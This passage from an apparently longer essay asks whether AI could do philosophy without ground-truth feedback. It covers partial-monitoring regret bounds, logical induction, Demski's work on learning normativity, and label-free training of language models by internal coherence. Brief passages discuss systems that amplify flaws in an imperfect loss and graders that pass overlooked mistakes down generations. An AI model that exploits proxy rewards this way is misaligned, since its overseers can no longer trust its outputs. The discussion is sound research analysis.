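Partial monitoring is the mathematical theory of learning from incomplete feedback. *Partial monitoring* (Bartók, Foster and colleagues, 2013) describes it as a game with two tables, both known to the learner. For each combination of action and outcome, one table gives the learner's loss and the other gives the signal the learner sees. In each round, the learner picks an action while the environment picks an outcome. The learner then sees the signal, but neither the outcome nor the loss. Regret here is relative to the best single action in hindsight.

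Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the best achievable regret can grow with the number of rounds T in only four ways, so it does not vary smoothly with the quality of the signal.

| What the signals allow | Growth of the worst-case regret | Rough size at T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning is unnecessary, because one action is always at least as good as the rest | 0 | 0 |
| The learner can compare the leading actions without using worse ones | √T | 1,000 |
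| The learner can compare the leading actions, but only by sometimes using worse ones | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| No signals allow the learner to compare some of the leading actions | T | 1,000,000 |

Bartók and colleagues prove this for games with finitely many actions and outcomes, but their result for adversarial environments excludes certain games, such as those with duplicate actions. *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (2018) completes the classification, and *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring* (2025) reports that the classification also holds for a class of games with infinitely many outcomes.

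A learner can avoid the last row without seeing the right answers or even its own losses. Bartók and colleagues give the example of a seller facing buyers who each have a secret maximum price. If there is no sale, the seller has a fixed loss, say $5. If there is a sale, the loss is the buyer's maximum minus the price. The seller sees only whether the buyer buys, so it never learns how much more a buyer would have paid.

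The seller can still compare a price of $10 with one of $11 using sales alone. If maximum prices are in whole dollars, buyers whose maximum is below $10 make no difference, since they buy at neither price. Those whose maximum is exactly $10 buy only at the lower price, so charging $11 loses the seller $5 on each of them. Everyone else buys at either price, so charging $11 earns a dollar more from each. If 60% of buyers accept $10 and 54% accept $11, the higher price loses 30 cents per buyer on average and gains 54 cents, for a net gain of 24 cents.

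However, to compare $10 with $12, the seller must also try $11, even if that price is worse than both. The game is in the T^(2/3) row because the seller must use a worse action to get information.

A forecaster who can see the right answer to a question in exchange for a penalty is in a similar position. Suppose the forecaster checks m questions at random out of T, and each check adds one unit to its loss. Its estimate of a method's average loss is off by about 1/√m, which could add about T/√m to its total loss. The checks add m. These two amounts are equal when m is T^(2/3). For a million questions, that means checking 10,000, or 1%. Philosophy could therefore get a useful guarantee from a small number of right answers, as long as the questions with known answers are a fair sample.

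### A hopeless game

Games in the last row are called hopeless. According to *On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023), a game is hopeless if no information can show which actions are best, for example because two actions produce the same feedback. Bartók and colleagues give a less obvious example, in which the signals are quite informative. It has two actions and six outcomes:

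| Outcome | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from action A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Loss from action B | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The learner can identify each of the first four outcomes after it happens, but outcomes 5 and 6 produce the same signal. Suppose that in every twenty rounds, outcome 1 occurs nine times and the ambiguous signal appears eleven times. Action A gains 45 over action B in the nine rounds with outcome 1. If the ambiguous signal always comes from outcome 5, B gains 33 over A in the other eleven, so A is better by 12 overall. If it always comes from outcome 6, B gains 55 over A in those rounds, so B is better by 10 overall.

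The learner sees the same signals in both cases. The best compromise is to choose B in five rounds out of eleven, which gives a regret of about 0.27 per round in either case, or about 2,700 over 10,000 rounds. Any other mix does worse in one of the cases. A learner might guess correctly and have no regret, but no method can guarantee this.

The theorem concerns games with known tables, so applying it to philosophy is an interpretation. The natural application treats a philosopher's answer as the action, the truth as the outcome, and intuitions and arguments as the signal. If people would have the same intuitions and hear the same arguments whatever the truth was, the game is hopeless. Critics of moral realism describe this situation when they say that moral facts might have no effect on what anyone feels. If intuitions do depend on the truth, and philosophers know how, the game may belong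 in a better category. Philosophy may not be hopeless, but because philosophers disagree about the signal table, nobody can currently use the theorem to show that it isn't.

### Intuitions as data

The most direct way to fill the gap is Zhu's view that philosophers fit theories to intuitions. He gives examples in the comments on *My take on agent foundations*. The paper that introduced logical induction begins with a list of properties that good reasoning about mathematical uncertainty should have. Zhu treats these properties as data points and the definition of logical induction as a hypothesis that fits most of them. Similarly, expected utility maximisation fits a list of intuitions about rational choice. He thinks utilitarianism and deontology, which bases morality on duties, each fit many moral intuitions but are far from satisfactory.

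On this view, philosophy progresses the way science does, when a simple new theory fits the data much better than the old ones. Zhu grants that philosophers agree less than scientists about what the data are. He blames this mostly on confusion, and suspects that a sufficiently rational AI would find that philosophy is a variant of science. The reader who questioned his account blamed the disagreement on philosophy's circularity. Any theory can be challenged through its assumptions, and other fields tend to pass on to philosophy the questions that have no agreed foundation.

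Sparse, noisy data can still be workable if the errors are independent, because independent errors average out. But many errors in intuition probably aren't independent. For example, people tend to neglect the scale of a problem because they can't picture large numbers, and this would bias their answers to every question about large populations in the same direction. The theory that best fits these intuitions would also neglect scale. When Zhu's ideal theorist sets some intuitions aside as noise, the choice depends on which theory the theorist prefers, because there are no right answers to show which intuitions are mistaken.

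Intuitions are much better evidence for some questions than for others. Zhu describes them as intuitions about what our concepts should mean. If a question is about what people mean by "knowledge", their judgements about cases help determine the right answer, so a method that converges to those judgements gets close to that answer, whereas people's judgements don't help determine whether God exists. Intuitions also help determine the right answers in ethics if those answers are what people would value after suitable reflection, although their present intuitions are then still a proxy for later ones.

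The blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues in *Can AI do philosophy?* that moral facts can in principle be verified if they are facts about what people would value in some idealised situation, but that whether they are facts of this kind is itself a philosophical question whose answer nobody can verify.

### Is philosophy different from other fields?

The philosopher Timothy Williamson, formerly professor of logic at Oxford, thinks philosophy is much less unusual than most people suppose. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, a forum post from April 2026, summarises his view that philosophy is a science, though not a natural one, and differs from other sciences no more than they differ from each other. He thinks its methods are not fundamentally different from theirs, and that it advances through small contributions from thousands of people. He usually argues by taking an alleged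 difference between philosophy and science and trying to show that it is unimportant or rests on a wrong description of one of them.

If he is right, the lack of observed answers shouldn't set philosophy apart. Mathematics seems to support him, since mathematicians establish theorems without experiments. But other people or a computer can check a proof line by line, and the result doesn't depend on whether the reader finds the theorem plausible. This check can show that a conclusion follows from certain axioms, but not that the axioms are true. Philosophers can check their arguments the same way, but most of their disputes are about premises.

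Williamson also urges philosophers to use formal models where possible and to derive a range of testable predictions, according to *Must Do “Must Do Better” Better* (2025), a talk that criticises part of his view. Successful tests would give philosophy some of the feedback it lacks, but only for claims that yield predictions.

An argument about *Newcomb's problem* in the comments on the April post shows why feedback might not settle even a question with measurable results. In the problem, a very reliable predictor lets someone take either a closed box or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. The closed box contains $1 million if the predictor expected the person to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. One commenter couldn't understand people who recommend taking both boxes while admitting that those who take only the closed box end up richer on average. Another replied that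 the difference in earnings is part of the problem's description, so anyone surprised that people can admit it and still recommend both boxes has misunderstood them. Some people who would take both think a perfectly predictable choice isn't free, so they consider only situations in which the predictor could be wrong.

Running the experiment a thousand times and publishing the earnings wouldn't change either side's mind, because both would have predicted roughly the same figures. They disagree about which comparison determines whether a choice is rational. So even with the outcomes available, they lack the agreed loss function that the proof requires.

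The April post argues that if Williamson is right, AI systems that could automate the sciences should also be able to automate philosophy. Its author thinks Dai's opposing view is more likely to be correct, but isn't very confident. A commenter asks why, if philosophy is just another science, people have imperfect but useful formal accounts of science and mathematics but not of philosophy. Williamson could answer that philosophy is at an earlier stage. Physics once lacked a formal account too, so the lack of one doesn't prove that philosophy is different in kind. However, the guarantee depends less on whether philosophy is a science than on whether feedback can distinguish right answers from wrong ones, which probably varies from one philosophical question to another.

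### Borrowing a track record

People seem to know some things that nobody can check directly. Bentham's Bulldog lists several, such as that stars that have moved beyond the visible universe still exist, and that the universe is billions of years old and did not appear five minutes ago with false signs of age. We believe these things because they follow from ways of reasoning that have worked well where we could check the results.

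Carl Shulman has proposed using this approach for philosophy, as Bentham's Bulldog describes. Developers would train many highly capable AI systems with different habits of reasoning. Some would rely more on intuitions, for example, and others would give more weight to simplicity. The developers would compare the systems on questions whose answers people can check, in fields such as mathematics, physics and forecasting, and then ask the most successful ones about philosophy.

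The theorems about expert advice would cover the first stage, where the right answers are revealed, but not the move to questions whose answers nobody can check. Any method can be altered to reverse its conclusions on only those questions. The altered method has exactly the same track record as the original, so no amount of testing can distinguish them. A prior that favours short descriptions may give the original more weight, but as with green and grue, that depends on the choice of universal machine.

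Shulman could reasonably reply that nobody would build the altered method. Real methods differ in general habits that affect many subjects, so success in physics may be good evidence of sound habits in ethics. Williamson's view would help most here, because it implies that the same habits are useful in both. Bentham's Bulldog calls the proposal arguably the most promising one, but sees two ways it could fail. Good reasoning about checkable questions might consist mostly of finding simple theories that fit the data, and this skill might not carry over to uncheckable ones. Or moral knowledge might require the right starting intuitions, which skill at physics would not supply.

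Another proposal in the same essay is to have human philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning. The best of these systems then grade the next generation, and so on. This relies on the plausible idea that people can recognise better philosophy than they can produce. But the grades are only a proxy for good reasoning, so if the philosophers overlook a certain kind of mistake, training for high grades won't discourage it, and the resulting systems will grade the next round. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that the process might lead in several directions without reaching the truth, but thinks that outcome is far from obvious. The essay puts the chance that people could in principle build AI systems that find the right answers to important moral questions at about 60%.

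### Answers that arrive late

Questions that pass from philosophy to science do eventually get answers. Ancient philosophers argued about whether matter consists of atoms, for example, and physicists and chemists settled the question much later. A commenter on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* thinks philosophers are poor at finding answers but good at separating a manageable part of a large question for another field to work on.

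These late answers could serve as a ground-truth sequence. A historian could collect questions that were once philosophical, look up what different schools said about them, and score the schools' methods against the answers. A long delay would not by itself prevent this, since late feedback can still show which methods were better.

The answered questions are the ones that turned out to be open to experiment or proof, so they aren't a random sample, and the methods that do best on them may do badly on the rest. Suppose method A is right on 90% of the questions that science eventually answers but only 50% of the others, while method B is right on 70% of both kinds. If science answers 10 questions out of 100, A gets 9 of them right and B gets 7, so A has the better record. But over all 100 questions, A gets 54 right and B gets 70.

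In the game with paid checks, the forecaster chooses at random which questions to check, so the 1% with known answers are representative of the other 99%. Philosophy has no such random choice. If scientific progress determines which questions get answered, the answered ones may be misleading about the rest, even if there are many of them.

The sample is still some evidence. If a method was usually wrong about atoms, motion and the mind, we would need a good reason to trust it on other questions. The selection may also be milder than in this example, because the ancient Greeks didn't know which of their questions would become physics, so they probably reasoned about all of them in similar ways. But the same ignorance makes it hard to estimate how strong the selection is now, when we can see only the questions that remain.

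### Feedback and AI progress in philosophy

If feedback matters this much, learning systems should improve fastest where it is easy to get. Dai makes a similar argument in *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (January 2024). Image generators at the time often drew hands badly, but this was fairly easy to fix because anyone can recognise a bad hand at a glance and developers can always take more photographs. In philosophy, he points out, good training data are scarce and much of what people label "philosophy" is unhelpful. People also can't recognise a bad answer as quickly as a bad hand.

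Recent evidence fits his prediction, though little of it is about philosophy. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report rapid progress on tasks where success is easy to verify, and see "a growing chasm" between these and open-ended tasks. They had leading AI agents do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

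METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested philosophical judgement more directly and reported the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff judged that none of the evaluations designed by models were useful. The article relates this to reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts. Reinforcement learning has produced large gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the result, but is harder to use where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

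These results don't show that missing feedback is the cause. Open-ended tasks also tend to be longer and messier than verifiable ones, and there may be fewer good examples of them to learn from. Philosophical arguments are also hard to score, because a test needs a standard of correctness. If that standard is human judgement, the test measures how well models match a proxy for correctness, and a model with better judgement than people could score worse.

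Models have nevertheless learned a good deal of philosophy without a stream of right answers. Bentham's Bulldog places their answers below the level of doctoral students and above that of most undergraduates. This is roughly what one would expect, since training on human writing and ratings can bring a model close to the level of the people it learns from. Bentham's Bulldog also points out that philosophy needs no laboratory, so it might advance faster than fields that have to wait for experiments. That is an advantage only if the systems can detect their own progress. One could test Dai's explanation by comparing how fast models improve at formal logic, where a computer can check each step, with how fast they improve at ethics, where it can't.

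## Can tests of internal consistency replace ground truth?

Philosophers rarely find out whether an answer is right, but they can often tell when two answers are inconsistent. Someone who thinks it 90% likely that insects feel pain and 30% likely that they don't has made a mistake, whatever the truth about insects. Perhaps a reasoner could get closer to the truth by correcting such mistakes, without ever seeing a right answer.

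The nearest existing theorem concerns mathematics. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues ask how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Ordinary probability theory requires people to be at least as sure of a claim's consequences as of the claim itself. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, this follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so a perfectly coherent reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. Real people don't meet this requirement because they haven't worked out every consequence of what they know. A shorter account, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), offers logical induction as a partial solution to this problem.

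### A market in sentences

We can treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market with shares in every sentence of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic. A share is worth $1 if its sentence is true and nothing if it is false. If the reasoner gives a sentence a probability of 0.75 today, anyone may buy or sell shares in it today for 75 cents.

A theorem prover works alongside the market. Each day it adds finitely many sentences to a public list and never removes any. On day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem of arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. A way of labelling all sentences true or false is *plausible* on a given day if it agrees with the list so far and follows the logical rules for words like "and" and "not". Many plausible labellings are impossible, but the prover hasn't ruled them out yet.

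A *trader* is a rule that chooses each day's purchases and sales based on the prices so far. It must be efficient, meaning the time it takes to choose its orders for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Its orders must also vary continuously with the prices, so a tiny change in a price can't turn a large purchase into a large sale.

Continuity matters because some sentences are about the market's own prices. One example is "The price of this sentence today is below 50 cents." A share in it is worth $1 if the price is below 50 cents, because the sentence is then true, and nothing otherwise. A trader who bought at every price below 50 cents and sold at every other price would profit whatever price the market set. But if a trader's orders vary continuously with the price, then somewhere between buying and selling there is a price at which it does nothing, and the market can choose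 that price.

A trader *exploits* the market if its possible gains are unlimited but its possible losses are not. These gains and losses are calculated by valuing the trader's holdings each day under every labelling still plausible that day. A market is a *logical inductor* if it meets the *logical induction criterion*, which is that no efficient trader exploits it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for every theorem prover of this kind, some program computes prices that meet the criterion. Roughly, the program considers more traders each day, combines their orders into those of one large trader, and looks for prices at which that trader would make no trades.

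### What a trader can exploit

Suppose a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, a trader buys one share a day, and the prover lists the sentence on day 100. By day 99 the trader has spent $49.50 on shares that might still be worthless. From day 100 every plausible labelling makes the sentence true, so the trader is $50 ahead that day and gains another 50 cents each day after that.

A trader can also exploit a pattern without knowing any of the answers. Suppose each sentence in an endless series states that some very distant digit of π is a 7. One in ten of them is true, in no order that an efficient trader could detect, but the market prices each at 20 cents. The trader sells one share, waits until the prover settles that sentence, pays out $1 if the digit is a 7, and then sells a share in the newest sentence. After 1,000 sales, it has received $200 and paid out about $100. It can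 lose only a limited amount from an unlucky start, and its profit grows without limit. A logical inductor's prices approach ten cents, which prevents this exploitation.

Both traders had to wait for the prover to settle the sentences they traded, but a trader can also profit from sentences that are never settled. Suppose the prover shows that at least one of two sentences is true but never settles which. A trader buys ten shares in the first at 20 cents and ten in the second at 30 cents, for $5 in total. At least ten of these shares are worth $1 each under every plausible labelling, so the trader is at least $5 ahead.

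This trade would work on Carlsmith's Giovanni, whose three intuitions about saving children and buying suits can't all be true. If Giovanni gave each a probability of 0.9, a trader could sell him a share in each for a total of $2.70 and would owe him at most $2. To stop losing money, he would have to lower the three probabilities until they added up to no more than 2. But giving up any one of the three claims would do this equally well.

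Even the average of two logical inductors can be exploitable. *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* gives an example based on sentences about a market's own prices. The first market prices these sentences near 50 cents. The second market is built to withstand slower traders, who have time to work out what the first market does, so it prices the true sentences near $1 and the false ones near zero. The average is about 75 cents for true sentences and 25 cents for false ones. A trader can buy the sentences priced at 75 cents and sell those priced at 25 cents, gaining about 25 cents on each once it is proved or disproved. By contrast, an average of universal mixtures is always another universal mixture.

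### What follows from the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues derive many properties from the criterion, usually proving each one by describing a trader that would exploit any market lacking that property.

The price of every sentence converges. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy one share each time it was low and sell it each time it was high. The trader would earn at least 20 cents a cycle and never hold more than one share.

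The limiting prices are also coherent, meaning they obey the laws of probability. The price of every theorem tends to $1, and that of every sentence the prover refutes tends to $0. If the prover shows that two sentences can't both be true, the limiting price of "one or the other" is the sum of their limiting prices. A trader could exploit any lasting departure from these rules.

A reasoner could achieve coherence in the limit just by waiting for proofs, but a logical inductor can assign high prices to theorems before they are proved. Suppose an efficient program generates a sequence of theorems with longer and longer proofs. For all large enough n, the market's price for the nth theorem is close to $1 by day n, even if the prover won't reach that theorem for centuries. The paper compares this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved results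 after verifying enough of them.

If the prover can never prove or refute a sentence, its limiting price is strictly between zero and $1. If the price tended to zero, a trader could buy one share when it fell below 50 cents, another when it fell below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on. The trader would spend at most $1 in total and own more and more shares. Since some plausible labelling always makes the sentence true, the trader's possible gains would have no limit. The trader would therefore exploit the market even though nobody ever learned whether the sentence was true. A similar argument shows that the price can't tend to $1. The limiting price is also at least a fixed multiple of 2^(−κ), where κ is essentially the sentence's description length, so this lower bound is higher for simpler sentences.

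The closest link to universal induction comes from adding new sentences b₁, b₂, … that no axiom mentions and reading them as the bits of an unknown sequence. Let P(x) be the limiting price of the claim that the sequence begins with x. Then for some constant C above zero,

P(x) ≥ C·M(x) for every string x

The limiting prices P therefore dominate M. On any sequence, their total log loss exceeds M's by at most log₂(1/C) bits, and their regret relative to any hypothesis ν in M's class is at most K(ν) + log₂(1/C). M does not dominate P, because P gives positive probability to the set of complete, consistent extensions of the usual axioms of arithmetic, and M gives that set probability zero.

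Putnam's argument still holds, because a program can compute the prices on any given day but not their limits. Something like a diagonal sequence also exists for the daily prices. If sentence n states that its own price on day n is below 50 cents, the market prices it close to 50 cents that day, so the market loses about one bit on every sentence. A slower program could compute the market's prices and judge every sentence correctly. The criterion allows this failure because it protects the market only against efficient traders, much as a mixture of time-limited predictors is guaranteed to do well only relative to predictors with the same limit.

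### Where truth still enters

The program that sets the prices depends on a theorem prover, which philosophers don't have. The prover sends it a stream of information like "#8517 is false" and "#92305 or #19666 is true", and the program needs no information about what the sentences mean. From this stream it develops good probabilities for all of arithmetic or, with a different prover, for all of set theory. But the stream is its only source of information about which sentences are true. The existence theorem covers any prover, including one that lists the doctrines of a mistaken school of philosophy. With that prover, the market's probabilities for those doctrines would approach 1.

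A list of everything philosophers find obvious might be worse, because it would probably contain contradictions. Once the prover has listed both a sentence and its negation, no labelling is plausible, so no trader can make further gains or losses, and every market meets the criterion whatever its prices.

A logical inductor's guarantee against bias depends on its learning answers in time. Suppose sentences come in batches of 1, 10, 100 and so on, and the sentences in each batch are either all true or all false, depending on whether a distant digit of π is even. The right price for each sentence is 50 cents. But if a batch of a billion turns out to be true, at least 90% of the sentences up to that point are true, and the prices look badly biased. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the average bias tends to zero on any suitable selection of sentences if an efficient program can work out the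 earlier answers in that selection before the market has to price the next sentence. They write that without such feedback, the prices "might be pure guesswork."

For sentences the prover never settles, even the limits of the prices aren't fixed. The standard axioms of set theory, if they are consistent, neither prove nor refute the *continuum hypothesis*, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets. We can build a logical inductor whose price for it tends to 90 cents by giving the market's program an extra trader with a large budget that buys the sentence whenever its price is below 90 cents and sells whenever it is above. If the price stayed below 90 cents, this trader would pile up shares, and its possible gains would have no limit. The program sets prices to prevent this, so the price has to approach 90 cents. If the extra trader uses 10 cents as its threshold instead, we get another logical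 inductor over the same axioms, whose price tends to 10 cents. Both inductors are coherent and resist every efficient trader, but further computation will never bring their prices together.

Many philosophical claims are probably in a similar position. Nobody has a list of accepted axioms from which a prover could derive that insects have moral standing or that they don't. A market in moral sentences could rule out impossible combinations of views, and its probabilities would end up coherent, but one market could settle on 90% for the claim that insects have moral standing and another on 10%. Anyone who wants more definite answers can add premises. If a market is a logical inductor, its prices conditional on an extra sentence form a logical inductor over the axioms plus that sentence. A utilitarian and a contractualist could each add their own principle this way, as long as it was consistent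 with the axioms, and the theorems' guarantees would hold for both.

The theorems also put no bound on how long convergence takes. A logical inductor would still be a logical inductor if we set all its prices to zero on day 23, or changed them on any finite number of days. Nor can any program calculate how long convergence takes. Suppose one could calculate, for every theorem and every margin, a day after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of $1. We could then decide whether any sentence of arithmetic is a theorem, which no program can do. We would run the prover and watch the sentence's price at the same time. If the sentence is a theorem, the prover eventually lists it. If it isn't, its limiting price is below $1, so we would eventually see a price too low for a theorem at that date.

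### Epistemic pits

In *My take on agent foundations*, Zhu claims that satisfying the criterion is both necessary and sufficient for avoiding permanent "epistemic pits", meaning errors that a reasoner never escapes. His reason is that any such pit corresponds to a pattern in the reasoner's prices that a trader could exploit forever. If he is right, the vague question of whether a reasoning process will get permanently stuck becomes the precise question of whether it satisfies the criterion.

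The correspondence holds for errors that the prover eventually exposes and an efficient trader can detect, but it is less convincing for other errors. If the continuum hypothesis is false, a market whose price for it tends to 90 cents seems to be in a pit, but no trader profits from this. Zhu could reply that the market has made no mistake, since no information it ever receives will count against its price. That reply may be reasonable in set theory, but in ethics it would mean that someone who is 90% sure of a false moral view and never finds a reason to change it isn't stuck. A moral realist would not accept this.

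Zhu also hopes that a formal criterion would let people verify that a system reasons well, even if it is built from neural networks that nobody can interpret. Watching the system's behaviour could not establish this, because meeting the criterion does not depend on any finite number of days. Every finite record of probabilities is therefore consistent with both meeting the criterion and failing it. Verification would require a proof about the system's program. Another commenter on the post thought verification was irrelevant. In this commenter's view, engineers trying to build a rocket without calculus or orbital mechanics would mainly lack an understanding of what they were doing, and logical induction is a step towards a similar understanding of good reasoning.

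Dai objected in the comments that such research concerns rationality in general, not competence at philosophy. He granted that MIRI's researchers do philosophy when they work out what probabilities for mathematical claims should be like, but he didn't think their results explain how they do it. He found Zhu's view that the two abilities go together plausible but wasn't convinced by the arguments. He pointed out that someone might discover an algorithm for philosophy but be unable to carry it out efficiently, and that a robot might work out what rationality requires without acting on it, if its philosophy module were connected only to a loudspeaker.

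The logical induction paper itself gives Dai's side some support. Garrabrant and colleagues turned a list of intuitions about good reasoning into a single criterion, and their algorithm does nothing similar. They note that it finds new theories by brute force, going through every efficient way of detecting a pattern, and that it cannot decide what to think about next. In Dai's model of philosophy, people propose ideas and arguments as well as evaluate them. Logical induction offers an account of part of the evaluation, for arguments that someone has already formalized.

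### When no feedback is fully trusted

A theorem prover lists only statements that follow from its axioms, so a logical inductor can rely on every statement listed. Philosophers have to rely on intuitions and expert verdicts, any of which may be wrong. Abram Demski has worked on how a system could learn from such fallible feedback.

In *Learning Normativity*, Demski uses "normativity" to mean correct behaviour, in the sense people have in mind when they say "should". He describes norms as the outcome of a complex negotiation between people, which need not amount to maximising anything. Language is one of his main examples. Nobody can state all the rules of English, the rules people do state don't quite fit how they speak, and no speaker's usage is the standard of correctness. Yet children learn English, and it makes sense to say that someone could use it better than any present speaker does.

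If learning works there, it doesn't always need a reference answer. *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* starts from the problem that nobody has a perfect loss function. A system that optimises an imperfect one very hard tends to find and amplify its flaws. A common response is to make the system uncertain about the right loss and let it learn from people. But then it needs a way to interpret what people tell it, and that may be wrong too. Demski wants a system that can accept correction at every level, including corrections to particular answers, to which feedback it trusts, to how it learns which feedback to trust, and so on. People can't give separate feedback for infinitely many levels, so what the system learns at one level has to carry over to others. In research notes from 2019, Demski complained that standard reinforcement learning has a fairly limited notion of feedback and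 said he wanted to study much richer ones.

A mixture that treats expert errors as random picks up the prejudice of the experts who always dismiss insects. Demski's learner could also be told that these experts have a blind spot about small animals, and could then discount their verdicts on insects while still relying on their other verdicts. It might even treat similar blind spots elsewhere as more likely. But somebody still has to notice the blind spot, and the learner has to judge whether that person is right. If it may doubt every signal at every level, it can explain all its feedback equally well by supposing that its teachers are reliable or that they are systematically wrong. Which explanation it favors then depends on its initial trust, as it did for Clara and Dan. Demski has described what such a learner should be able to do, but no theorem guarantees that it would converge to correct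 norms.

### Training on consistency instead of labels

Language models offer a way to test whether consistency can replace right answers in practice. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), Wen, Ankner and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models on labels the models had produced themselves. They started with *pretrained* models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training on human feedback.

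In each task, the model labeled a series of claims true or false, such as "this solution to the problem is correct". The method, internal coherence maximization, searches for a set of labels with a high score. The score rises with *mutual predictability*, which is how confidently the model can predict each label from all the others, and falls with each logical contradiction. The logical rules were very simple, such as that two different answers to a sum can't both be right, or that if response A is better than response B, then B isn't better than A. The search begins with about eight random labels. It then adds or revises one label at a time, repairs any contradictions, and usually keeps the change if the score improves. Finally, the researchers trained the model on the labels and compared its accuracy with that of a model trained on external labels.

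| Task | Trained on the model's own labels | Trained on outside labels | Earlier method based on logical consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics problems | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) | 67.0% |
| Telling true answers from common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response | 68.0% | 65.5% (labels from crowd workers) | 53.0% |
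| Guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) | not reported |

The models had scored close to chance on the first three tasks when the researchers simply asked for answers. People scored about 60% on the blog posts, so on that task the method brought out an ability that human labels could not have taught. The results looked so good that the team suspected the correct labels had leaked. They removed the labels from the files and repeated the experiment, and one team member reproduced the findings with separate code.

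The last column of the table suggests that logical rules alone contribute little to the result. The earlier method searches inside the model for a feature that behaves consistently when a claim is negated, but critics had pointed out that many features other than truth do this. Wen and colleagues use four claims to show how their own method narrows the choice: that lying is more harmless than honesty, the reverse, that cheating on a programming test is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse. The logical rules allow four ways to label these claims. Mutual predictability favours the two in which honesty and correct code get the same label. One labels them as more harmless than lying and cheating, and the other labels them as less harmless. Both are consistent, but the method picks the first because the model already gives it a higher probability, having been trained on a great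 deal of text in which people treat honesty as harmless.

To find the limits of the method, the researchers invented a person who likes poems about the sun. In each pair of poems, the better one was whichever mentioned the sun, but they told the model only to judge which poem was better. The model did no better than guessing. Its concept of a good poem differs from this person's taste, so making the labels more coherent can't lead to the right answers. When the researchers removed the logical rules, the search on the helpfulness task almost always ended with the same label for every claim, which makes each label very easy to predict from the others.

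The researchers also trained a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, using 5,000 comparisons that the model had labelled itself. On average, this assistant matched one trained with Anthropic's human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding. The scoring model trained on the model's own labels was less accurate on average than the one trained on human labels. On two difficult sets of test questions, most scoring models did little better than chance, while the one trained on human labels reached 66%.

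The result on common misconceptions is the most encouraging for philosophy. Human writing contains many popular errors, yet the model's most coherent labels mostly agreed with the truth. A model might therefore also represent good philosophical arguments differently from popular ones, and searching for coherent labels might reveal the difference. But for each misconception in the test, somebody had already established the right answer and written about it. If few people have defended the best view about insects, the search may miss it, as it missed the preference for poems about the sun.

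Another experiment suggests that the method's mistakes follow a pattern. The researchers made labels with the same overall accuracy as the method's own but with the errors placed at random. Models that used these labels as examples did worse than models that used the method's. The researchers suspect that the method's labels, including the wrong ones, fit the model's own representation of a correct answer, and errors of that kind don't average out. The researchers could count the errors only because they had correct labels to compare with, and for the helpfulness task even those were majority votes among four people.

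### Where the supervision comes from

In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) try to explain why such methods work. They consider lists containing one answer to each question, and define a list's *coherence* as the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole list. This probability is found by multiplying together the probability of each answer given the previous ones, as for the bits of a sequence. A coherent list therefore has a short description when the pretrained model is used to encode it instead of a universal prior. They note that the universal prior is the most famous choice, and argue that the best prior is the one closest to the distribution that the right answers come from.

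Their theorem concerns training with some correct labels. It gives a lower bound on a list's accuracy, which is its accuracy on the labelled questions minus a penalty of

√((2L + log₂e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N)

Here L is the description length of the list in bits, N is the number of labelled questions, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. Suppose L is 100 bits and δ is 5%. The penalty is then about 32 percentage points with 1,000 labelled questions and about 3 with 100,000. As N falls towards zero, the penalty grows without limit, so the bound guarantees nothing without correct labels. Qiu and colleagues offer a conjecture about when training with no labels has the same result.

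The theory also assumes that the probability of a list of answers doesn't depend on their order. A reasoner who follows Bayes' rule satisfies this assumption exactly, but a language model that reads examples one after another satisfies it only roughly. Philosophers whose views depend on which argument they heard first violate it. Qiu and colleagues see their work as a more practical formal account of reflective equilibrium, and report preliminary experiments in which measures of coherence tracked truthfulness better than asking a model to judge the answers.

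They trace the missing supervision to pretraining. The search for coherence uses no labels, but the model has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it by people who had checked what they wrote. In school mathematics, a model that predicts such writing well comes close to predicting right answers. On the moral standing of insects, the writing records what people have thought, and nobody knows how close that is to the truth.

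## Does agreement among philosophers show convergence?

When nobody can check an answer, people often count how many experts accept it. If hundreds of philosophers thought about a question separately and most reached the same answer, their agreement would seem to be good evidence for that answer. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out conditions under which such agreement is good evidence.

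### What agreement would prove

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each philosopher in a group has a probability p of choosing the right one, independently of the others. By Condorcet's *jury theorem*, if p is above 1/2, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and its probability of being right tends to 1. If p is 0.6, the majority is right about 75% of the time in a group of 11 and about 98% of the time in a group of 101. In a group of 1,001, the chance that the majority is wrong is less than one in a billion.

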